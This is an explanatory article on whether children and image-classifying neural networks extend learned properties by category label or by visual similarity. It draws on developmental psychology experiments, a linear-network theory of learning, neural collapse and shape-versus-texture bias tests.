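# Do neural networks generalise by category label or by visual similarity under distribution shift?

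## What is the difference between generalising by label and generalising by looks?

Property extension means judging whether a new item has a property after learning that other items have it. A learner can do this by category, assuming that what is true of one bird is true of other birds, or by visual similarity, assuming that what is true of one small, dark, winged animal is true of others that look like it. Members of a category tend to look alike, so the two methods usually give the same answer, and that answer doesn't show which one the learner used. The same problem arises with neural networks. It matters most when a network is given pictures unlike the ones it learned from, because the two methods may then give different answers.

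The question comes from a test in developmental psychology. In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) showed people pictures in sets of three. One set held a flamingo, a bat and a blackbird that looked more like the bat than like the flamingo. Twenty undergraduates read that the flamingo's heart has only a right aortic arch and the bat's heart only a left one, and then had to say which the blackbird has. Someone who answers "right" is generalising by category, because the blackbird and the flamingo are both birds, while someone who answers "left" is generalising by looks. Over twenty such sets, the undergraduates followed the category in 86% of their choices.

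The design works only if the blackbird looks like the bat, so the researchers had eighteen undergraduates rate how alike the pictures in each pair looked, on a scale from 1 to 7. Pairs meant to look alike averaged 5.49, and pairs from the same category averaged 2.46.

Four-year-olds got simpler facts. In one set, the experimenter named a tropical fish "fish", a dolphin "dolphin" and a shark that looked like the dolphin "fish", and had the child repeat the names. The child then heard that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and that the dolphin pops above the water, and had to say how the shark breathes. Children followed the category in 68% of choices. A control group that saw only the shark, with no facts about the other animals, answered correctly 53% of the time, about what guessing would give, so the 68% did not come from what children already knew about sharks. In a second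 control group, children saw the same pictures and heard the same facts, but the experimenter called the shark a "dolphin". Label and looks then supported the same answer, and children chose it 88% of the time.

The no-conflict control is cleverer than it may appear, because not one picture changed. When the shark was a "fish", children gave it the dolphin's way of breathing in 32% of choices; when it was a "dolphin", they did so in 88%. One spoken word made the difference. (Two of the twenty sets had to drop out of the control for want of a plausible second name.)

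Children's choices also depend on the property in question. Gelman and Markman asked another group about properties that depend on appearance, such as weight. For example, if this fish weighs 20 pounds and this dolphin weighs 100, how much does the big shark weigh? Category choices fell to 49%. That average is a little misleading, since four of the twenty children consistently went by looks, four consistently went by category and the other twelve followed neither consistently. But going by category is not always right, because a large fish does not weigh the same as a small one. A test that scores every choice based on looks as a mistake will therefore penalise sensible answers.

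### Is a shared name a sign of kind or one more resemblance?

Gelman and Markman concluded from their results that young children already expect things with the same name to share hidden properties. The psychologists Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher interpreted the same results differently. In their 2004 account, SINC (similarity, induction, naming and categorization), young children extend properties only by overall similarity, and a name is one of the features that determine it. Names count heavily because sounds capture young children's attention more than sights do, but the weight of a name declines with age.

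A toy calculation shows why the triads can't easily separate the two readings. Suppose a match in name adds *w* to the similarity of two items and a match in looks adds *v*. The blackbird then scores *w* with the flamingo and *v* with the bat. If *w* is somewhat larger than *v*, the child will usually pick the flamingo's heart, even with no idea what a bird is. In the no-conflict control, one item matches in both name and looks, so it scores *w* + *v* while the other scores zero, and the choices become nearly unanimous. So 68% and 88% are roughly what either account predicts. *Inductive generalization with familiar categories* (Godwin and Fisher, 2015) reports that a full mathematical model along these lines reproduced the original pattern of choices.

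Sloutsky and Fisher also found that young children, unlike adults, judge two things to look more alike when they share a name. Noles and Gelman (2012), in *Disentangling Similarity Judgments from Pragmatic Judgments*, dispute this finding. They argue that a child's judgement may depend on what the child thinks is being asked as well as on how the things look.

In one of the original experiments, Gelman and Markman gave the two members of a category different names, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", so that no matching sound tied them together. If a name counts only as a sound, *w* drops out and children should go by looks. Instead, sixteen children followed the category in 63% of choices, which is reliably above chance. This is evidence against the simplest form of the similarity account, but it is weak. Four-year-olds know few synonyms, so the researchers also used pairs like "rose" and "flower",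 which are not true synonyms. In addition, when another group had only to decide which coloured dot to put on the third picture, a task where category is irrelevant, 57% of choices still followed the category. That figure did not differ reliably from chance, but it is close to 63%. The two groups do look different child by child, since 6% of the children in the synonym condition went by looks more than half the time, against 25% of those placing dots.

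The weight questions seem to me-too accounts of naming a harder problem than the synonyms do.

 By a "me-too" account I mean one on which a name merely adds itself to the other resemblances.

Category choices made up 68% of responses for properties such as breathing, but 49% for properties such as weight. If the sum of matches alone decided the choice, the two rates should be the same, because the pictures and names fix the sum whatever the property is. A defender could reply that the question steers attention towards size or towards names. That is possible, but the plain sum doesn't include an effect of attention.

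Sloutsky's group took the opposite approach and removed the name. Kloos, Fisher and Sloutsky (2005), in *Dissociation between Categorization and Induction Early in Development*, taught sixteen children aged four and five about two invented kinds of bug-like animal, ziblets and flurps. Ziblets always have more fingers than buttons, and flurps have fewer. The two kinds didn't differ in any other visible way, so a ziblet looked as much like a flurp as like another ziblet. The children practised with feedback and then sorted new animals with 95% accuracy (the researchers excluded four more children who failed to learn the rule). The children were then shown animals in triads. The experimenter pointed to one animal, said that "this one" had, for instance, thick blood, and asked which of the other two had it too. One of the two was the same kind but looked different, and the other looked similar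 but was the other kind. Nobody named any of the animals at this stage.

The children chose by kind only 27% of the time. They still remembered the rule, because they sorted the same test animals with 82% accuracy immediately afterwards. So a child can know how to apply a category and still not use it to extend a property from one animal to another. Sloutsky, Kloos and Fisher reported the same pattern in *When Looks Are Everything* (2007).

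Susan Gelman and her colleagues objected that a ratio of fingers to buttons is nothing like a natural kind. Gelman and Natalie Davidson repeated the experiment in 2013 and got almost the same figure, 27.5%. When they made the categories richer, so that ziblets and flurps differed as animals differ from machines, with their own habitats and connected features, category choices rose to 78%. But Sloutsky, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptual influences on induction*, point out that the richer version also made the categories easier to tell apart, because a single visible mark on the antennae replaced the ratio and the experimenter drew attention to the contrast. Category choices reached 46% in one of Gelman and Davidson's control experiments, which used a simpler rule and patterned features without the richer story. Sloutsky and colleagues varied the conceptual information and the ease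 of telling the categories apart separately. They concluded that conceptual information has very little effect on four- and five-year-olds, and that only adults extend properties by category without help in directing their attention.

Results are less one-sided with familiar objects than with invented bugs. Godwin and Fisher showed preschoolers photographs of rabbits, clocks and other objects they could name, but gave no names during the test. Contrary to the similarity account, no age group from three to five favoured the lookalike, but the youngest children did not reject it either, as the rival account predicts they would. When the experimenters added words, a shared description such as "brown" shifted choices at every age, while a shared category name such as "bird" had no effect on the three-year-olds. This second result fits Sloutsky and Fisher's account fairly well. Tarlowski's *Ontological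 Constraints in Children's Inductive Inferences* (2018) provides evidence against their account, because children who were given no category names preferred to extend an internal feature from an animal to a different-looking animal than to a toy replica that looked like the first. This preference was not general with vehicles and toy vehicles.

The safest reading is that a spoken name has a large effect on young children, while a category they must work out for themselves has a smaller effect, which depends on how familiar the category is and how easily they can spot what defines it. Tarlowski cites a distinction that Fisher and colleagues draw between category-consistent and category-based inferences. An inference is category-consistent if it assigns the property to a member of the same category, and category-based if the learner used the category to make it. Choices in a triad show whether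 a child's or a network's inferences are category-consistent, but do not by themselves show that they are category-based.

### Where a label can enter a neural network

An image classifier is a network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "flamingo" or "bat". Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called a hidden representation. For now, we need only the last one, which the network uses to compute the scores. During training, a procedure compares the scores with the correct class and slightly adjusts the network's weights so that the correct class scores higher next time.

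A category label, the name of the class an item belongs to, can enter this process in three ways. It can be the training target, the correct answer that the training procedure uses to adjust the weights. It can be a word supplied with the item, as when the experimenter called the shark a "fish"; vision-language models, which take text as well as pictures, can receive a label this way. It can also be the class that the network infers from the picture, which may be wrong, as a classifier may well mistake the blackbird for a bat.

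People who compare networks with children often overlook these differences, which weakens the comparison. Gelman and Markman's children were told that the shark was a fish, so they didn't have to infer it. The children who learned about ziblets had names as training targets but heard none at test, so they had to work out each animal's kind from the picture. An image-only classifier is also trained on names and given only the picture at test. If it extends a property by looks, the proper comparison is with the ziblet children's 27%, not with the 68% of children who heard a name.

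Suppose someone trains an image-only network to name animals, freezes its weights, and then teaches it a new property by fitting a small function *g* to the hidden representations *h(x)* of pictures of flamingos, which have the property, and bats, which lack it. At test, the network receives a picture of a blackbird without a label, and its answer is *g(h(blackbird))*. Any two pictures with the same representation must get the same answer, whatever their names, so the labels can affect the answer only through what training did to *h*. The network will tend to attribute the property to the blackbird if learning to name birds has brought blackbirds and flamingos together in the respects that *g* uses, and will tend not to if the blackbird's representation is still among those of the bats.

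This limit also applies to the inferred class, since the network computes it from *h* too. In addition, training a classifier on names only requires it to predict names from features, not to use a name to infer anything else. *The Role of Linguistic Labels in Categorization* (Deng and Sloutsky, 2010) tested people in both directions. They predicted an animal's name from its features, or a missing feature from its name and the remaining features. When the animal resembled its own category only weakly, adults predicted the missing feature better than the name, which suggests that they treat a name as more than another feature. Young children showed no such advantage, though the groups were small, with twelve or thirteen people in each analysis.

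### What counts as looking alike

An image-only network gets all its information about a test item from the pixels, so in one sense it can only generalise by looks. The distinction between generalising by label and by looks is meaningful only if we can measure visual similarity independently of the labels under study.

Human ratings are the measure Gelman and Markman used. They are easy to understand, but people who know that two things are both birds may rate them as more alike for that reason, and Sloutsky and Fisher have disputed how well the original pictures were matched. Differences between pixels involve no human judgement at all, and they are a poor guide to what anyone sees: moving a bird a few centimetres across an otherwise identical photograph changes a great many pixels. A third option is the distance between the codes that a network gives to two pictures. A common choice is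 the cosine, which for codes *u* and *v* is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where *u* · *v* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The cosine is 1 when the codes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

If the codes used to measure similarity come from the network under test, after it has learned the names, two birds may have similar codes because they share a name. A researcher who then finds that properties follow "similarity" is using a measure that already partly reflects the label. Codes from a separate network that never trained on those names largely avoid this problem, and human ratings provide a check on them.

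### Why the test needs a shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. If *x* is a picture and *y* its label, the joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) differs between training and use. The triads contain a small, deliberate shift, because things that look alike mostly share a name in a child's ordinary experience but not in the triads.

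Suppose every bird in a training set is pale and has a beak, and every bat is dark and has none. Colour and beak are both cues, features of the input that help to predict the label. "Pale things are birds" and "beaked things are birds" fit the training data equally well, and more pictures of the same sort won't separate the two rules. A blackbird will, because it is dark but has a beak. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one rule when the data allow both. In a network, it may come from the architecture, the training procedure or the random starting weights. Sloutsky and Fisher's heavy weight on words and Gelman and Markman's early expectation about names are two proposals about the inductive bias of a four-year-old.

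However, colour and beak are both parts of how an animal looks, and most tests of image-only networks also compare visual cues, such as pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A network that relies on the beak has picked a better cue for birds, but this doesn't show whether it generalises by label or by looks. Testing that requires changing the label while keeping the pictures the same, as the experimenter did by calling the shark a dolphin. The nearest equivalent for an image-only network is to train two copies on the same pictures, with blackbirds labelled "bird" for one and "bat" for the other, then teach both the same property of flamingos and compare what they predict for the blackbird. Repeating this with several pairs of copies that have different starting weights would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

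## How does a network decide which new items get a learned property?

The function *g* that learns a new property is usually a linear layer, which multiplies each number in an item's hidden representation by a weight and adds up the products. The score for item *j* is *w* · *h*ⱼ, where *h*ⱼ is the item's representation and *w* is the list of weights. Because *g* is this simple, we can work out exactly which other items will get the property.

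Suppose the weights start at zero, the rest of the network stays frozen, and the network learns a single fact, that item *i* has the property. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a linear layer, that direction always lies along the code of the training item. So *w* is a multiple of *h*ᵢ after one step and still a multiple of *h*ᵢ after a thousand. Training ends when item *i* scores 1, and any other item *j* then scores

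ŷⱼ = (*h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ) / ‖*h*ᵢ‖².

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) adjust only the weights for the new property, so that learning it doesn't disrupt what the network already knows. The property then extends to another item *j* in proportion to the dot product of *j*'s code and the code of the item on which the network learned it. When all codes have the same length, the dot product is proportional to the cosine from the previous section. Otherwise, doubling the length of *j*'s code doubles the dot product at the same angle, so cosines alone can mispredict how strongly the property extends to *j*.

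As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the codes for the flamingo, the bat and the blackbird have only two entries each. The first is a category axis of strength *a*, positive for birds and negative for bats. The second is an appearance axis of strength *b*, positive for small dark animals and negative for large pink ones. The blackbird is (*a*, *b*), the flamingo (*a*, −*b*) and the bat (−*a*, *b*).

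Train the flamingo towards +1 (a right aortic arch) and the bat towards −1 (a left one). The first step adds the flamingo's code to the weights and subtracts the bat's, which makes *w* proportional to (2*a*, −2*b*). The blackbird's score is then proportional to

2*a*² − 2*b*² = 2(*a*² − *b*²).

This is −6 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so the network predicts that the blackbird has the bat's type of heart, and +6 when *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, so it predicts the flamingo's type. If training continues until the flamingo's score is exactly +1 and the bat's is −1, the blackbird's score is (*a*² − *b*²)/(*a*² + *b*²), which is −0.6 in the first case and +0.6 in the second.

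Here the network extends every property to new items by the similarity of their codes, with no separate procedure for categories. It therefore generalises by category only if members of a category have similar codes. The child in Sloutsky and Fisher's account also generalises by similarity, but in the network, training can change what counts as similar.

Tests of the same network can also give different results depending on whether they teach one fact or two contrasting facts. All three animals share features such as eyes and a body, which a third entry, *c*, can represent in each code. This entry cancels when the network learns about both the flamingo and the bat, but not when it learns only about the flamingo. With *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 3, learning only about the flamingo gives the blackbird a score of 6/14, or about 0.43, for the flamingo's heart, and the bat 4/14, or about 0.29.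 With the same codes, the blackbird got the bat's heart when the network learned both facts.

### What sets the two strengths?

In their 2004 book *Semantic Cognition*, Timothy Rogers and James McClelland trained a multilayer network to produce the properties of various plants and animals. The network's internal codes for animals and plants separated first, then those for birds and fish and for trees and flowers, and finally those for individual items. Because this was a simulation, it was hard to tell which aspects of the data or the network produced this order. Saxe, McClelland and colleagues derived the order mathematically for a simpler network.

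Their network takes an input *x* that identifies an item, such as a canary. One table of weights turns *x* into a hidden code, *h* = *W*₁*x*, and a second turns the code into predicted properties, ŷ = *W*₂*h*. Both steps are linear, so a single table of weights could compute anything this network can. But the network learns differently from a single table because its two tables change together.

What drives the learning is the table of correlations between items and properties. The singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits this table into a sum of simple patterns:

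Σ = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern *k* has an axis *v*ₖ, on which every item has a position (animals on one side, say, and plants on the other). It also has a set of properties *u*ₖ that go with the axis, such as moving for animals and having roots for plants. The singular value *s*ₖ measures how strong the pattern is in the data.

In a variant of the example that Saxe and colleagues use, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. The decomposition gives an axis that groups all four items together, with strength √7 ≈ 2.65, and an axis that separates animals from plants, with strength √3 ≈ 1.73. Two more axes, each with strength 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

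If the network starts with small random weights, the learned strength *a*ₖ(*t*) of each pattern follows an S-shaped curve:

*a*ₖ(*t*) = *s*ₖ*E* / (*E* − 1 + *s*ₖ/*a*ₖ(0)), with *E* = exp(2*s*ₖ*t*/τ),

where τ depends on the learning rate. The strength stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at *s*ₖ. The wait is roughly proportional to 1/*s*ₖ, so the network learns broad, strong distinctions before fine, weak ones. Up to a rotation that changes no dot product, the code of item *i* on axis *k* is

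√*a*ₖ(*t*) · *v*ₖ(*i*).

In the triad, the strength *a* is the animal's position on the bird–bat axis multiplied by the square root of the learned strength of the bird–bat pattern.

We can stop training at different points, teach the network that the canary has a new property, and use the dot-product formula to see which items get it. The canary always scores 1.

| Axes learned so far | Salmon | Oak or rose |
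|---|---|---|
| All four items together | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Also animals against plants | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Also canary against salmon and oak against rose | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Early in training the property spreads to everything, later to animals, and finally mostly to the canary. Saxe and colleagues note that children's inferences narrow similarly with age. A network with only one layer of weights has no such broad stage, because it learns all the axes at nearly the same time. The two-layer network also makes temporary errors about facts it has seen. Halfway through training it predicts that a salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon and canaries are alike but not yet how they differ.

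Names have no special status in this theory. If we add the words "animal" and "plant" to what the network must produce, the strength of the animal–plant axis rises from 1.73 to 2.24, which is the same rise that a second pair of properties like moving and having roots would bring. What makes a category strong is that many items share many properties. Saxe and colleagues put this into a single quantity, coherence. Suppose *K*ₒ items out of *N*ₒ share *K*f features out of *N*f, and each of those features occurs with probability *p* in the category's members and *q* elsewhere. Then

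coherence = [(*p* − *q*)² / *q*(1 − *q*)] × *K*ₒ*K*f / √(*N*ₒ*N*f).

At a coherence of 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. This threshold is low enough that, when the term in square brackets equals 1, the network can learn a category of forty items that share forty features among 1,000 items and 1,600 features.

A network that learns many properties might be expected to generalise more by category than by appearance, because birds share feathers, beaks, eggs and many other properties, while small dark flying things have little else in common. Training gives an image classifier much less information about these shared properties, since its only targets are names.

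The theory also suggests one reason why models differ in how they extend a new property. Saxe and colleagues compared pairs of networks that learned the same task. When both networks started from small random weights, the similarities between item codes were nearly the same in each. When both started from large random weights, they gave the same answers on every trained item, but the similarities between item codes differed. According to the dot-product formula, the networks in this second pair would extend a new property to different items, and no test on the old task would reveal this difference.

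### What changes when the inputs look alike?

All of this depends on the assumption that the inputs are almost uncorrelated, which Saxe and colleagues make to get exact solutions. The blackbird's input is then no more like the bat's than like the flamingo's, and appearance can affect the codes only if properties such as "dark" are among the outputs. This matters a great deal for pictures, because the triad sets the resemblance between blackbird and bat against the label.

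The training rule itself doesn't need the assumption. After a lesson on item *i*, the change in *W*₁ shifts the code of any other item *j* by

λ*W*₂ᵀ(*y*ᵢ − ŷᵢ)(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ),

where λ is the learning rate and *y*ᵢ − ŷᵢ is the error on item *i*. The last factor is the overlap between the two inputs. With uncorrelated inputs it is zero, and a lesson about bats leaves the blackbird's code where it was. Such a lesson can matter only indirectly, by changing *W*₂ and so the way later lessons about blackbirds move their code. With pictures, each lesson about bats drags the blackbird's code along, and only lessons about blackbirds or about birds that resemble them can pull it back.

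With images, the strength of an axis also depends on how much the images vary along it, not only on properties. Pictures differ a lot in overall darkness but only slightly in whether a small beak is visible. If both predict the label equally well, darkness still has the larger correlation with the label, so a linear network learns it faster. The codes of a network with random weights also already reflect similarity between inputs to some extent. Training on images therefore starts with *b* ahead of *a*, and learning from the labels has to reverse that.

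Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, show that a network which minimises the usual classification loss also maximises the information that its codes carry about the category. In networks with many units, this stretches the code space near the boundary between two categories and compresses it well inside each one. For example, if a series of pictures changes gradually from a bat into a bird, the code changes little over the first and last pictures but a lot over a few in the middle.

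Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal illustrate this with artificial data and handwritten digits. For the triad, their result suggests that training on "bird" and "bat" should help most with animals like the blackbird, which look as if they could be either, but only if the network has been trained on enough borderline animals to put the boundary in the right place.

### What happens if training goes all the way?

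When someone trains a classifier long past the point where it gets the training pictures right, the codes of each class tend to converge on a single point. Vardan Papyan and colleagues described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure it by comparing the spread within two classes with the distance between them:

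*V* = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average codes of the two classes and Var₁ and Var₂ are the average squared distances of their members from those averages. Under collapse, *V* goes to zero. The class averages also move as far from one another as they can, until every pair is equally far apart.

Suppose the classes were "bird" and "bat". After a full collapse, the blackbird and the flamingo have the same code, *b* is zero, and the network applies whatever it learns about one in full to the other. This is generalisation purely by category, which isn't altogether desirable for properties such as weight. A linear layer on top of fully collapsed codes couldn't learn that a large bird weighs more than a small one, because it would receive the same numbers for both.

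If "flamingo" and "blackbird" were separate classes, as species usually are in large image collections, full collapse would have the opposite effect. With 1,000 equally distant classes, the cosine between any two class averages, measured from their common centre, is −1/999. The flamingo is then no closer to the blackbird than to the bat or a teapot, so a property learned for flamingos extends only to flamingos. Whether more training helps a network generalise across birds therefore depends on whether the training labels group them as birds.

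In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) followed six image classifiers over 400 passes through the training data. They used the final layer's weights for each class as its code and compared the similarities between classes with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Agreement with WordNet rose quickly at the start. The most similar classes grew more alike until about the 15th pass in convolutional networks and about the 40th in transformers (two common designs for image networks), then moved apart again. The average similarity between classes ended near zero. This is roughly what we would expect if networks learn broad groupings first and training on narrow labels then weakens them. The results don't show whether those groupings came from category or appearance because, as Filus and Żarski note, things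 with related meanings often look alike.

The results so far concern classes seen in training. Galanti and colleagues tested whether collapse extends to new classes. They trained networks on 5 to 60 classes and measured *V* for classes the networks had never seen. The new classes formed clusters, which were tighter when the network had trained on more classes. However, in three of the four image collections, these clusters remained much looser than those for trained classes; the exception was a set of handwritten characters. A 2022 follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, accordingly makes the more cautious claim that collapse generalises "to a certain degree".

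Loose clusters can still be useful for extending a property to new items. Galanti and colleagues froze a network and fitted a linear layer to five new classes from Mini-ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The property here was the new class name. With one example of each class, the layer classified 58% of new pictures correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. With five examples of each, it classified 72% correctly.

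There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the new classes are drawn at random from the same pool as the old ones, so it doesn't cover many of the distribution shifts that people worry about. Members of each new class also mostly look alike, so a network that relied only on visual similarity could also do well.

### Do trained networks' codes follow category or looks?

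Some researchers have tried to measure *a* and *b* by comparing networks with people. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) used 4.7 million human judgements about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. In each trial, a person saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. The researchers gave the same task to VGG-16, an image classifier, by finding the two pictures whose codes had the largest dot product and treating the third as the odd one out. The dot product between codes also governs how a network extends a learned property to new items.

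They then looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict the choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people and which from the network, judged whether each was about meaning (such as food), appearance (such as roundness) or both. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while most of the network's were about appearance or a mixture. Even dimensions that seemed to match differed in detail. For example, the network's animal dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. These results suggest that *b* is large in VGG-16, although a dimension that raters call "mixed" may carry a lot of category information.

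Language in training appears to help. Mahner and colleagues found a smaller, though still present, bias towards appearance in CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) used the same human judgements in a stricter test. An algorithm had to match each object in the human data to the same object in a model without seeing the objects' names, using only the pattern of similarities among the objects. It matched about 20% of objects correctly for the best CLIP models, where chance is about one in 1,854. For networks trained on images alone, without labels or captions, it matched individual objects no better than chance, but it did beat chance at matching objects to the right broad category, such as animals or vehicles.

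Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks*, trained a network without labels to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same picture (cropped or recoloured, for instance). When they tested it on kinds of object it had not trained on, the kinds it confused with one another fell into groups much like human semantic categories. Labels could not have caused this, so whenever a network's codes group animals together, the reason may be only that animals look alike.

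Separating the effects of category and appearance requires items whose category and appearance disagree. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) used objects made to look like animals, such as cuddly toys and a butterfly-shaped rattle. Tarlowski used toy replicas in a similar way with children. Duyck and colleagues measured the distances between the codes that AlexNet, an older image classifier, gave to the pictures, on a scale where the average pair scores 1. The animal-shaped objects were 0.77 from ordinary objects and 1.18 from animals, so the network grouped them with other objects rather than with the animals they look like to us.

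By contrast, the human visual system at first responds more to what an object looks like than to what it is. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex* (2023), Chen, Leys and colleagues recorded people's brain activity with scalp electrodes. The earliest responses to animal-shaped objects closely resembled responses to real animals, and signs of what the objects really were came later and were weaker.

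This result may still be consistent with the finding that networks generalise by appearance, because a toy cow has the outline of a cow but the surface of a toy. A network that relies on surface cues such as plush and plastic would group it with objects even if it had learned nothing about toys as a category. Duyck and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing a network that relies more on shape than on texture, but it did not represent the animal-shaped objects as more similar to animals either. That weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because toys and animals also differ visually in other ways. The training labels may also matter, because AlexNet had learned from ImageNet, a photograph collection with a class for teddy bears.

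Vision-language models could supply a better measure of visual similarity, one that doesn't come from the network under test. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked several of these models to rate how alike every pair of 360 rock photographs looked. The ratings recovered dimensions that people use, such as lightness, grain size and shininess. GPT-4o's ratings were better than human similarity ratings at predicting how people sort rocks, probably because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. But the prompt explicitly asked about visual similarity, so the results are little evidence of how the same models would extend a learned property.

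Duyck and colleagues found that changing the labels reversed whether AlexNet placed animal-shaped objects nearer to animals or to ordinary objects. They retrained the last two layers of two copies of the network on pictures from the same three sets: animals, ordinary objects and animal-shaped objects. One copy learned to group the animal-shaped objects with animals, and the other learned to group them with objects. In new pictures, the first copy placed them at a distance of 0.53 from animals and 1.47 from objects, while the second placed them 1.70 from animals and 0.37 from objects. A third copy learned only to tell animals from objects and saw no animal-shaped objects during retraining. It placed them 1.62 from animals and 0.38 from objects, further towards their true category than before retraining.

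These figures come from the network's output layer, which had only two units after retraining, one for each answer, so we would expect its codes to follow the labels. In the layer below, which a new property would normally use, Duyck and colleagues found the same trend for the networks trained on animal-shaped objects, but it was smaller. They didn't then teach the networks anything new about animals. The dot-product formula predicts that a fact about cows would spread further to toy cows in the first copy than in the second, which a simple experiment could test.

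## What do tests with conflicting visual cues measure?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image classifiers. They used pictures with the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Each picture is a cue conflict because its shape and texture point to different categories.

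CNNs could classify pictures with scrambled shapes but did badly on sketches, which keep the shape and lose the texture. These and other findings didn't fit the view, held by many researchers at the time, that CNNs recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of sixteen categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur, and the bottle textures were pictures crowded with bottles. All four networks in the study classified all of these pictures correctly. A style-transfer program then blended objects with textures. It adjusted each image until a network's record of which features appear where matched the object photograph, and its record of which patterns occur together, regardless of position, matched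 the texture. The researchers made five images for each of the 16 × 16 category pairings, 1,280 in all, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

If a viewer gives the shape's category *n*ₛ times and the texture's category *n*ₜ times, then

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ).

The shape bias score excludes answers that name neither the shape's category nor the texture's. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of sixteen icons, and their shape bias was 95.9%. Among the networks, VGG-16 scored 17%, ResNet-50 22%, GoogLeNet 31% and AlexNet 43%. Another ten people were told to ignore the shape and pick the texture's category, but they still mostly picked the shape's. Children aged 4 to 15 also seem to rely heavily on shape and not on texture (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022, *The developmental trajectory of object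 recognition robustness*).

Both cues in these pictures are visual, so the score shows which kind of visual similarity the label follows, not whether category outweighs appearance. A cat-shaped object with elephant skin has no true category, and the instructions told people that there was no right answer. A network with a shape bias of 100% might still call the blackbird a bat if their outlines were similar enough. In terms of the appearance axis *b* and the category axis *a* from the previous section, the test splits *b* into shape and texture and doesn't measure *a*.

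### Are the conflicts fair?

Researchers treated this test as the standard one for several years. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find three faults in it. First, the "texture" also includes colour and pieces of local shape, such as recognisable bits of chair in a chair texture, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to those. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, while the shape occupies only part of it. This favours the texture because a CNN adds up evidence across positions. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes of the sixteen objects, which may have biased them towards shape.

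The original study offers some evidence for the second fault. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures out along the silhouettes of other objects, leaving the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images but didn't disappear. There is less evidence for the third fault. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment, but it had no conflict images, so we don't know how far the human score would fall without the icons. The children in Huber and colleagues' study also pointed at icons, so their results are uncertain for the same reason.

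Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often can't make out one of the two cues. An elephant texture, for instance, can obscure the shape of a keyboard. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in pictures and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People may therefore favour shape partly because they can't identify some of the textures.

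Kim and colleagues also object that the score ignores how often a network recognises either cue. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of pictures and the texture right in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that gets them right in 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise because a network has got worse at recognising textures, even if it has got no better at recognising shapes.

The choice of permitted answers also affects the measured bias. If a network's first guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test that allows only cats and dogs will record "cat". With all their usual classes available, the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested recognised the shape in 4% of the conflict images on average and the texture in 21%. With the answers restricted, the figures for the same networks and images were 20% and 30%. Those averages correspond to shape biases of roughly 16% and 40%. The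 networks favoured texture under both scorings, but much more strongly when all their classes were available.

Their replacement test shows each cue by itself. It has ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries, with 300 pictures of each. The score for a cue is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct label among the network's guesses, so a correct label in second place earns 1/2. Texture's share of the two scores combined is 0.49 for a standard ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images.

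That is close to no preference, but the figure depends on which objects are used. Shape and texture are tested on different categories, so replacing a few hourglasses with something harder would change it. Kim and colleagues also validate the test partly by checking that networks trained in various ways score as expected, which is weak support if those expectations are disputed. And because each picture contains only one cue, the test measures how well a network can manage with one cue alone, not how it chooses between conflicting cues.

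### What happens when one cue is removed?

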